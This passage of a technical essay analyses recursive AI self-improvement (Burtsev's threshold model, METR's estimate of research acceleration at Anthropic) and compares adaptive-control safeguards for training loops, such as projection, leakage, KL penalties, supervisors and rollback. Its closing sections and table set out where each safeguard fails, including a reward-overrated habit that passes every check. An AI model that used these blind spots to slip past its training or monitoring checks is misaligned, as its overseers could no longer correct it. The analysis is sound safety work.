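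Testing the winner once on fresh questions after the search has ended removes the selection bias, as long as the results do not influence any further search. In the example with 1,000 equally good candidates, the winner's average advantage would fall from 1.6 points to zero. If the agent instead uses those questions to choose among five finalists, a bias of about 0.6 points returns.

### Gains that return through the next model

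So far, the agent has stayed the same while it tuned another model. If developers then use the improved model as their next research agent, each gain also changes the tuner. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this loop for a whole development organization, including its human researchers. In this model, "unstable" means that gains in capability amplify themselves, not that the AI models get worse, as in model collapse.

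Let x be capability, measured by how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen on a logarithmic scale. Capability then grows according to

x′(t) = r f(x(t)) exp(Φ(x(t − τ))).

Here r is the contribution of people, computing power and other outside inputs. The function f falls as the easier improvements run out, and Φ is the boost AI gives research. The delay τ is the time before an improvement makes later research more productive.

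Now suppose that a lucky discovery puts the developer slightly ahead of its expected path. The lead ξ follows

ξ′(t) = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ),

where v is the current speed of progress. The hardening rate σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. The recursive gain a is how much a rise in capability could increase research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that increase that survives testing, integration and other bottlenecks. The first term shrinks the lead because the developer has already used up some of the easier improvements. The second term enlarges it because better AI speeds up later research.

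The outcome depends on the ratio R = χa/σ. To see why, try a solution proportional to exp(λt), which gives

λ + vσ = vχa exp(−λτ).

If R is above 1, the right side is larger at λ = 0. As λ increases, the right side falls and the left side rises, so they meet at some positive λ and the lead grows. If R is below 1, no growing solution exists, because for any λ whose real part is zero or more, the absolute value of the left side is at least vσ and that of the right side is at most vχa.

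Neither the speed v nor the delay τ affects the threshold. With the MIT rule, delay caused instability because the corrections arrived too late. In Burtsev's loop, the feedback reinforces a lead, so delay only slows the lead's growth.

For example, if R = 1.2, vσ = 1 per year and τ = half a year, the lead doubles about every 5.5 years, compared with 3.5 years without the delay. Faster research shortens the doubling time, but never below 1.9 years, because the lead can grow by at most 20% in each half-year cycle.

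### Two developers below the threshold

Developers also learn from one another through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. Burtsev describes this with a matrix whose diagonal entries are each developer's own ratio R and whose other entries measure the transfer between them. Take two developers with the matrix

[0.6, 0.5; 0.5, 0.6].

On its own, each developer has a ratio of 0.6, so any lead would fade. The matrix has eigenvalues 1.1 and 0.1. An improvement that both developers share is multiplied by 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, so it grows. A difference between them is multiplied by 0.1 and soon disappears.

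If the delay dominates the timing, each cycle multiplies the developers' leads by roughly this matrix. When one developer gains a lead of 1 and the other has none, the leads after one cycle are 0.6 and 0.5, a total of 1.1. After ten cycles the total is about 2.6. Without any transfer, it would be only 0.006. As with the coupled pairs in the first section, the influence has to run both ways for the total to keep growing.

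### Models that predict a ceiling

A ratio above 1 does not imply endless acceleration. Burtsev also considers a research approach with a maximum capability X, where the hardening rate is β/(X − x) for some constant β. As x approaches X, research becomes so hard that R falls to zero. A new approach could raise X and start another period of amplification.

In one of Burtsev's simulations, R rises from 0.75 to about 1.06, then falls back below 1 when capability is 30% of the way to the maximum. Going from 50% to 80% of the maximum then takes 12 years, compared with 72 years without feedback. In another simulation, R never exceeds 0.2, but the same step takes 53 years. AI can therefore speed up a developer's progress a lot even if R stays below 1. Burtsev chose these parameters to illustrate the possibilities, and existing data do not determine the recursive gain, the surviving fraction or the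 hardening rate.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) derive a ceiling from fewer assumptions in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. If every revision raises a quality score that has a maximum, the total gain is finite, so the gains must shrink toward zero. They argue that an agent can escape diminishing returns only if the set of changes it can reach keeps growing. They suggest that new tools and tests might enlarge that set while the agent's weights stay frozen, but they expect the frozen model to impose a ceiling eventually.

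Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had coding agents revise their solutions to 55 software problems over four rounds, and the gains per round shrank toward zero. The amount of code changed also declined from one commit to the next in 401 development sessions. But 9,395 sessions from before AI tools showed the same pattern, so the data do not show that a fixed set of changes caused the decline, and nobody measured that set directly. The proposed test, which the researchers have not run, is to hold the model fixed and add tools one at a time.

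Other work predicts that drift, rather than capability, will be limited. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) let an 8-billion-parameter model improve its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. They measured drift with an index of changes in meaning, wording, structure and output distribution. The index averaged 0.335, below the limit of 0.44, while scores on programming tasks rose by 18%.

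This is weak evidence that the process is stable by itself, because the program stopped a task whenever the index passed its limit. Drift was still rising on 68 of the tasks. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure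 were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, and that a fit of two straight lines to the scores over time detects acceleration. METR estimated that the later line was 1.9 times as steep as the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

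METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI had similar difficulty isolating the cause in public data. Scores rose two to three times faster among reasoning models, but developers made several changes at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning. A separate index showed no acceleration.

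Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

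Private and public accounts also differed in emphasis. Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

Even an exact doubling would not reveal whether R is above 1. Burtsev's equation makes the missing information clear. Between two periods, and ignoring the delay,

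change in log speed = change in log r + (χa − σ) × change in x.

If progress became twice as fast while r tripled, the recursive gain was smaller than the hardening, and R averaged less than 1. If r grew by only half, R averaged more than 1. The published estimate is consistent with both cases. Ruling out faster growth in computing power does not show which case occurred, because steady growth also raises r. The 80% figure does not either, because it estimates how much AI contributes to the acceleration, not how much the next improvement in AI will add.

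METR has also proposed a cost-based measure called the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper than the humans below that budget and more expensive above it. Early results on speeding up the training of a small language model were weak. Such comparisons could show how research returns change as budgets grow, but measuring the recursive gain also requires tracing how an improvement affects the next round of research.

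*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-round experiment to test whether the system that revises a robot's learning procedure makes a better second revision because of what it gained from the first, and whether it then helps to improve itself. In the robot studies the paper reviews, performance and learning procedures both improved, but no study had isolated a gain due to recursion.

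## Safeguards and what each one guarantees

Nobody has measured the recursive gain of a whole development organization, but engineers can often keep a smaller loop within limits without knowing its gain exactly. Adaptive control has several standard modifications that do this. A convenient test for them is the example from the section on drift, in which the gain can only rise. The plant is y′ = ay + u + d with u = −ky, and the tuner uses k′ = γy². With a = d = γ = 1, the output stays near 1/(k − 1), and two neglected lags make the loop unstable once k exceeds 16.2.

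### Projection onto a bounded set

Projection confines a parameter to a region that the designer chooses. In a smooth version that Gaudio and colleagues describe, a parameter θ moves freely while its size is below m. Between m and a hard limit M, the algorithm multiplies any outward update by

(M² − θ²)/(M² − m²),

which falls from 1 at m to 0 at M. Inward updates stay as they are, so the size of θ never exceeds M. If the region is convex and contains the correct value, projection also preserves the usual stability proof, because removing an outward push cannot leave the estimate farther from the correct value than the original update would have.

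In the test loop, with the gain k starting at 2, a hard cap of 10 stops k at about t = 243 and leaves an output of 0.11. A cap of 20 also keeps k bounded, but the loop still becomes unstable when k reaches 16.2. If a were 12, a cap of 10 would leave the feedback too weak to stabilize the plant. Projection therefore helps only if the designer knows roughly which values of k are safe.

Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) that projection keeps all signals bounded, whatever the reference input, for a class of neglected dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. *Classical d-Step-Ahead Adaptive Control Revisited* (2019) reports that projection alone typically keeps the plant's state bounded under bounded noise.

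Projected gradient descent and weight clipping are close equivalents in machine learning. However, engineers seldom know which weights of a deep network are safe, so they usually can't define the region the weights should stay in.

### Leakage and its price

With leakage toward zero, the test loop's rule becomes

k′ = γy² − σk.

With σ = 0.01, the two terms balance where 1/(k − 1)² = 0.01k, which gives a gain of about 5.3 and an output of about 0.23. The gain no longer grows without limit, and the designer did not need to know a. However, the output is larger than without leakage, where it fell to 0.07 by t = 1,000. The gain at balance depends on the disturbance d, and k still passes 16.2 if d exceeds about 6.1.

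Leakage causes an error even when there is no disturbance. With d = 0 and no leakage, y goes to zero and k stays constant. With leakage, k falls whenever y is small, and once k drops below a, y starts to grow. The loop can settle only at k = 1, where a y of √(σa/γ), or 0.1, offsets the leakage.

The system bursts on the way there. Starting from y = 1 and k = 2, the gain rises to about 2.4 and the output almost vanishes. Leakage then lowers the gain, which falls below 1 at about t = 88. The output grows from an extremely small value to about 0.7 near t = 213 and drives the gain back up. Later bursts are smaller. In this noiseless calculation, making σ ten times smaller delays the first burst tenfold but does not reduce its height. Real noise would keep y from becoming so small, so the first burst would come sooner and be smaller. *Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with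 a σ-modification* (Hsu and Costa, 1987) showed that leakage alone can cause bursting.

*Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* derives a bound for a similar plant with an unknown parameter θ. Without a disturbance, the guaranteed final error is proportional to

|θ| √(σ/min(c, σ)),

where c is the strength of the ordinary feedback. Once σ is below c, it cancels, so weaker leakage does not improve the guarantee. The bound also depends on θ, which the designer does not know.

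### Variants of leakage

The error-scaled variant, called e-modification, multiplies the leakage by the size of the error:

k′ = γy² − σ|y|k.

The leakage now stops when y reaches zero. In the undisturbed example, the output goes to zero and the gain stays near 2.4. But the leakage is also weak when errors are small. With d = 1, the gain settles at 10.5 instead of 5.3, and it passes 16.2 when d exceeds about 2.5.

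Leakage can also pull toward a prior guess θ* instead of zero. *A New Leakage Term in the Adaptive Law* (Blažič, Matko and Škrjanc, 2008) points out that if the signals vanish, only this pull remains, so the estimate gradually returns to θ* and the controller forgets what it has learned. Leakage also biases the estimate more when signals are small. Suppose an estimator measures φθ, the true θ is 1, and leakage of strength 0.01 pulls toward zero. The estimate settles at φ²/(φ² + 0.01), which is 0.99 for φ = 1 but only 0.5 for φ = 0.1. The paper multiplies the leakage by φ², which keeps the estimate at 0.99 for any nonzero signal. Because this makes the leakage very weak when signals are small, the paper adds a further term proportional to |φ|.

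A fixed pull toward zero causes a related problem when a plant switches between modes, each with its own gains. Tao, Roy and Baldi (2020) note in *The Issue of Transients in Leakage-based Model Reference Adaptive Control* that the gains for inactive modes decay, so the controller has to relearn them after every switch.

When weight decay supplies the leakage in a network, the curvature of the loss takes the place of φ². Weight decay therefore hardly affects what the data strongly determine, but it erases much of what they weakly determine. This removes harmless drift, but it can also remove something the model learned from rare examples.

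Designers often combine safeguards. In *Robust Adaptive Lyapunov-Based MPC for Nonlinear Systems* (2026), a controller for a small quadcopter uses projection to keep its estimate of the input's effect positive, and leakage to pull that estimate toward the middle of the allowed range. Leakage toward zero would have pulled the estimate toward the value at which the bursting controller in the section on drift failed.

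### Dead zones

If adaptation stops while |y| is below 0.2 (a dead zone), the test loop's gain k levels off at 6 after about 41 time units, and the output stays at 0.2. The final gain depends on the disturbance d, so k still passes 16.2 if d exceeds about 3.

For controllers that estimate a plant's parameters, the dead zone's threshold usually has to exceed the effect of the disturbance. *Estimated optimality and robustness of nonlinear adaptive control systems under bounded disturbances* (2025) states a typical theorem, in which if the disturbance is below the level the designer assumed, all trajectories stay bounded and the controller meets its goal. Karafyllis and Krstic add that a dead zone alone gives only local robustness, meaning the starting error and the disturbance must both be small enough.

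Tsakalis tested a dead zone on the bursting example described earlier, with a threshold of 0.6 for a disturbance that never exceeded 0.5. The dead zone reduced the bursts considerably, but the tracking error came close to 2 while the reference input was strong, and the root-mean-square error was higher than without it. If the plant's parameters change over time, a dead zone cannot guarantee small peak errors.

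An alternative is to shrink the projection region as data arrive. Each measurement rules out parameter values that would require a disturbance larger than the assumed limit. In the earlier one-parameter example, a burst could produce an error of 20. A single measurement at an input of 10 narrows the parameter range from a width of 3 to 0.002, and later errors cannot exceed 0.03. In Tsakalis's simulation, this method still allowed a large first burst, but afterwards the error went to zero whenever the disturbance was absent.

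The method requires a fixed plant and a reliable limit on the disturbance at every moment. If the disturbance exceeds that limit, the measurements can be inconsistent with one another, and the estimator has to restart. The inconsistency is at least a clear sign that an assumption was wrong.

Karafyllis and Krstic combine a dead zone with extra damping and a gain that adapts more slowly as it grows. Their tuner uses

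z′ = Γe^(−z) max(V(y) − ε, 0),

where V measures the size of the plant's state, Γ is a constant, and the feedback strengthens with z. They prove that V eventually falls to ε or below and that z levels off, with no known limit on the disturbance. *Partial-State Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control For Strict-Feedback Systems* (2026) extends the approach to plants built as a chain of stages, with a controller that measures only part of the state. Since z never decreases, one large disturbance can leave the feedback stronger than necessary for good.

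In machine learning, an agent can require a minimum gain before it accepts a new model. This requirement is a closer match than early stopping because it lets adaptation resume.

### Normalization and clipping

The MIT rule became unstable when its input doubled, because its effective speed grew with the square of the input. Normalization removes this dependence by dividing the update by the size of the signals:

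θ′ = −γ e y_m/(1 + y_m²).

In the earlier example, doubling the input raised G from 0.6 to 2.4, past the stability limit of 2. With k_p = k_m = 1 and inputs of 1 and 2, normalization lowers G to 0.3 and 0.48, and no constant input can push it above 0.6. The designer still needs an upper bound on the plant's gain k_p, because if k_p is 4 instead of 1, large inputs bring G close to 2.4 and the loop is unstable again.

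Normalization limits how fast the gain adapts but does not stop it from drifting. In the test loop, k′ = y²/(1 + y²) is almost the same as y² when y is small, so the gain rises as before. This is one reason to combine normalization with other safeguards. *Robust Direct Adaptive Controllers with a New Normalization Technique* (1994) reports that adding a relative dead zone improves robustness. The threshold of a relative dead zone grows with the signals, as does the error from neglected dynamics.

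Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set length, so it works well against large signals. It cannot stop slow drift, because it leaves small gradients unchanged. It also does not limit how far the weights can move in total. With plain gradient descent, a maximum length of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, the weights can still move a distance of 100 in 100,000 steps.

Adam's division by √v resembles the control formula's normalization but can have the opposite effect. The 1 in the control formula ensures that normalization never lengthens a step, whereas Adam's effective learning rate rises as v shrinks. Adam's small constant ε has the same role as the 1, so Bai and colleagues could remove the instability by raising ε.

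### Test signals and fixed human data

Engineers can prevent drift by adding a test signal to the plant's input. In the bursting example with b = c = 1, equal changes in both estimates went undetected because the signals were constant. Adding 0.1 sin t to the input makes the output oscillate with an amplitude of about 0.07. For a simple gradient estimator with an adaptation gain of 1, equal errors in both estimates then shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 800 time units.

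A steady push of 0.0001 per unit of time would move the estimates by 1 over 10,000 time units without the test signal, but with it the deviation settles at about 0.08. Doubling the signal quadruples the strength of the correction but also doubles the disturbance to the output. The signal must have a frequency at which the model is accurate, as the dispute over Rohrs's example showed.

Exploration in reinforcement learning is a close match, since the policy takes actions by design whose results are hard to predict. Fixed human data in a training set also supply missing variation, and near the weights that fit these data best, their loss pulls the model back like a spring. This is leakage toward a useful target, with a pull that is strong where the human data are informative and absent where they are not. The earlier results on mixed data showed that a weak pull of this kind can prevent collapse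 and still leave a large error.

### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually subtracts a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model. If training finds the best policy under this objective, the probability of each answer is proportional to

p₀ exp(r/β),

where p₀ is its probability under the reference model and r is its reward. The penalty also limits how far the policy can move. Its total cost cannot exceed the gain in average reward, so with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the divergence is at most 10 nats.

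For small weight changes, the penalty is a form of leakage toward the reference weights, but it acts only on changes that alter the model's outputs. Blažič and colleagues rejected a law whose leakage similarly acted only along the current signals, because the parameters could still drift in other directions. A language model's weights can likewise change in ways that preserve its answers to the training prompts but alter its answers to other prompts. Weight decay acts in every direction, so it complements the penalty.

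A bad habit can spread even when the divergence is bounded. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers contain a habit that the reward model wrongly scores 0.5 higher. With β = 0.1, the odds of the habit rise 148-fold, so it appears in 60% of answers. Raising β to 0.5 limits it to 2.7%, but the penalty suppresses real improvements as strongly as it suppresses the habit.

The reference also has to stay fixed. If developers use β = 0.5 but replace the reference with the latest policy after every round, the odds grow by the same factor each time. After five rounds, the habit again appears in 60% of answers.

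Trust regions have the same weakness when used alone. They limit how far each update may move from the current policy, but they don't pull the policy back toward a starting point. This makes them closer to normalization, or to changing a controller in small steps, than to leakage.

### Supervisors that choose among controllers

A supervisor works outside the adaptive rule and accepts or rejects its result. In multiple model adaptive control, which Anderson reviews, engineers prepare several models of the plant and a controller for each. The supervisor compares the models' predictions with recent data and selects the controller for the model that fits best.

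That model may fail under the new controller, so a careful supervisor also certifies the switch, for example with the small-gain test in the section on learned rewards. The certificate depends on the accuracy of the measurements it is based on.

The same test can reveal an impossible goal. Suppose the plant with two lags in that section needs a gain of 100 to perform as desired. The certified increases shrink to zero as the gain approaches its stability limit of 67. The supervisor can then keep the last safe controller and report that the design goal is out of reach. A tuner without this check would continue past the limit.

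Rosa, Shamma and colleagues (2009), in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, use a supervisor that needs no model. It lets the adaptive rule choose a controller, runs it for a trial period and then checks whether

N(after) ≤ ρN(before) + l.

Here N is the largest recent size of the plant's inputs and outputs, with older values counting less, ρ is a number below 1, and l allows for disturbances. The supervisor disqualifies a controller that fails. If every controller fails, it reinstates them all, lengthens the trials and raises l.

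Rosa and colleagues proved that the signals stay bounded if the disturbances are bounded, the plant's whole state can be determined from the measurements, and at least one controller in the set stabilizes the plant. They tested the method on Rohrs's plant with a constant reference and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t, which had destabilized the original loop. The supervisor switched twice and then kept a stabilizing controller.

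The guarantee does not limit how large the signals become before that happens. Long trials leave a bad controller running longer, but short ones may disqualify a good controller before it has had time to work. Rosa and colleagues also acknowledge that simple limits on the gains could have stabilized this example if the designer chose them well.

### Rolling back a training run

A training run has an advantage over a physical plant, since software can restore its earlier state exactly. Barak Or (2026), in *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training*, uses this in a controller that checks every step. The optimizer proposes new weights, and the controller measures their loss y on a fixed set of 16 held-out examples. It accepts the step if

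y ≤ ŷ + ε,

where ŷ is a moving average of the losses at accepted steps and ε is a tolerance. Otherwise, it restores the last accepted weights and the optimizer's memory. A null step, described earlier, also rejects harmful moves, but it lets the tuner learn from them, while this controller discards everything.

By the main theorem, no accepted step can raise the measured loss more than ε above ŷ, the moving average of accepted losses. This follows directly from the acceptance rule, so it requires no assumption about the shape of the loss. A further result bounds the measured loss after t steps by its starting value plus tε, but the rule implies a tighter limit. If each accepted loss has weight α in the moving average, ŷ can rise by at most αε per step, so the loss stays below its starting value plus ε(1 + αt). With α = ε = 0.1, this allows a rise of about 2.6 in 250 steps and about 100 in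 10,000 steps. Both limits grow indefinitely, so a slow rise in loss can pass every check. Also comparing each step with a fixed ceiling would prevent this.

The small experiments trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, and a character-level transformer for 250 steps each, with 20 random seeds, and multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten steps starting at step 120. Without the controller, the loss jumped and recovered slowly, and the weights stayed unusually large. With it, the loss peaked lower and training soon returned to normal. Rollbacks rarely occurred outside the disturbed period, while a rule based on the training loss reacted later and raised frequent false alarms.

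Restoring the optimizer's state was probably important. Both models used AdamW, and the huge gradients would have inflated v, its running average of squared gradients. With the usual β₂ of 0.999 and otherwise steady gradients, this would still make steps about 60 times shorter at the end of the run. The slow recovery without the controller may therefore be due more to the inflated v than to damaged weights. The reported comparisons also omit gradient clipping, which would have removed most of this particular disturbance.

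Natural instabilities can be harder to escape. In Or's test, the cause lay outside the learner and ended after ten steps, so rejecting updates until then was enough. If the cause lies in the saved weights or the optimizer's memory, returning to the last accepted step restores it too. The controller may then reject every new proposal and stop making progress. The 375-billion-parameter run described earlier had this kind of problem, and engineers resolved it only by returning to an older checkpoint. A rollback system for long runs therefore needs older checkpoints and a rule for choosing among them.

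### Bounded parameters and wrong objectives

Every safeguard can work as designed while the result is still bad. For the policy whose reward model overrates a habit, projection can cap the weights, weight decay can stop them from drifting, and a fixed penalty with β = 0.1 can hold the policy near its reference. The loop then converges with the habit in 60% of answers. A rollback controller that measures progress with the same reward model accepts every update because the score keeps rising.

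Detecting this failure requires a measurement that does not share the reward model's error, such as human judgements of responses to a fixed sample of prompts. The judges can detect it only if the habit affects something they look for.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Assumption it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Unlimited parameter growth | A known region that contains good values and excludes dangerous ones | Instability or large bursts inside the region |
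| Leakage, weight decay | Slow drift | Useful values near the target of the pull | Bias, forgetting, bursts caused by the leakage |
| Error-scaled leakage | Drift, with less bias at small errors | Moderate disturbances | A weak pull that lets parameters reach unsafe values |
| Dead zone | Adaptation to noise | Usually a known limit on the disturbance | Permanent error, or bursts if the plant changes |
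| Normalization, gradient clipping | Updates that are too fast when signals are large | A limit on how strongly the learner or plant responds | Slow drift, or steps in the wrong direction |
| Test signals, exploration | Parameters that the data do not determine | Freedom to disturb the system where the model is accurate | Constant disturbance, or bias from a wrong model |
| Fixed human data | Drift away from the original data | Data that cover the behaviour that matters | Drift where the data carry no information |
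| Fixed reference-model penalty | Large changes in the policy's outputs | A good reference and a suitable β | Convergence to a habit that the reward overrates |
| Trust region | Large single updates | A distance that reflects real changes in behaviour | Many small steps in a bad direction |
| Certified switching | Changing to a destabilizing controller | A safe starting controller and accurate measurements | No certified controller that meets the goal |
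| Trial and disqualification | Staying with a destabilizing controller | At least one stabilizing controller in the set | Large signals during the trials |
| Rollback | Sudden harmful steps | A reliable probe and a healthy checkpoint | Slow decline, repeated failure from the same state, or harm that the probe misses |
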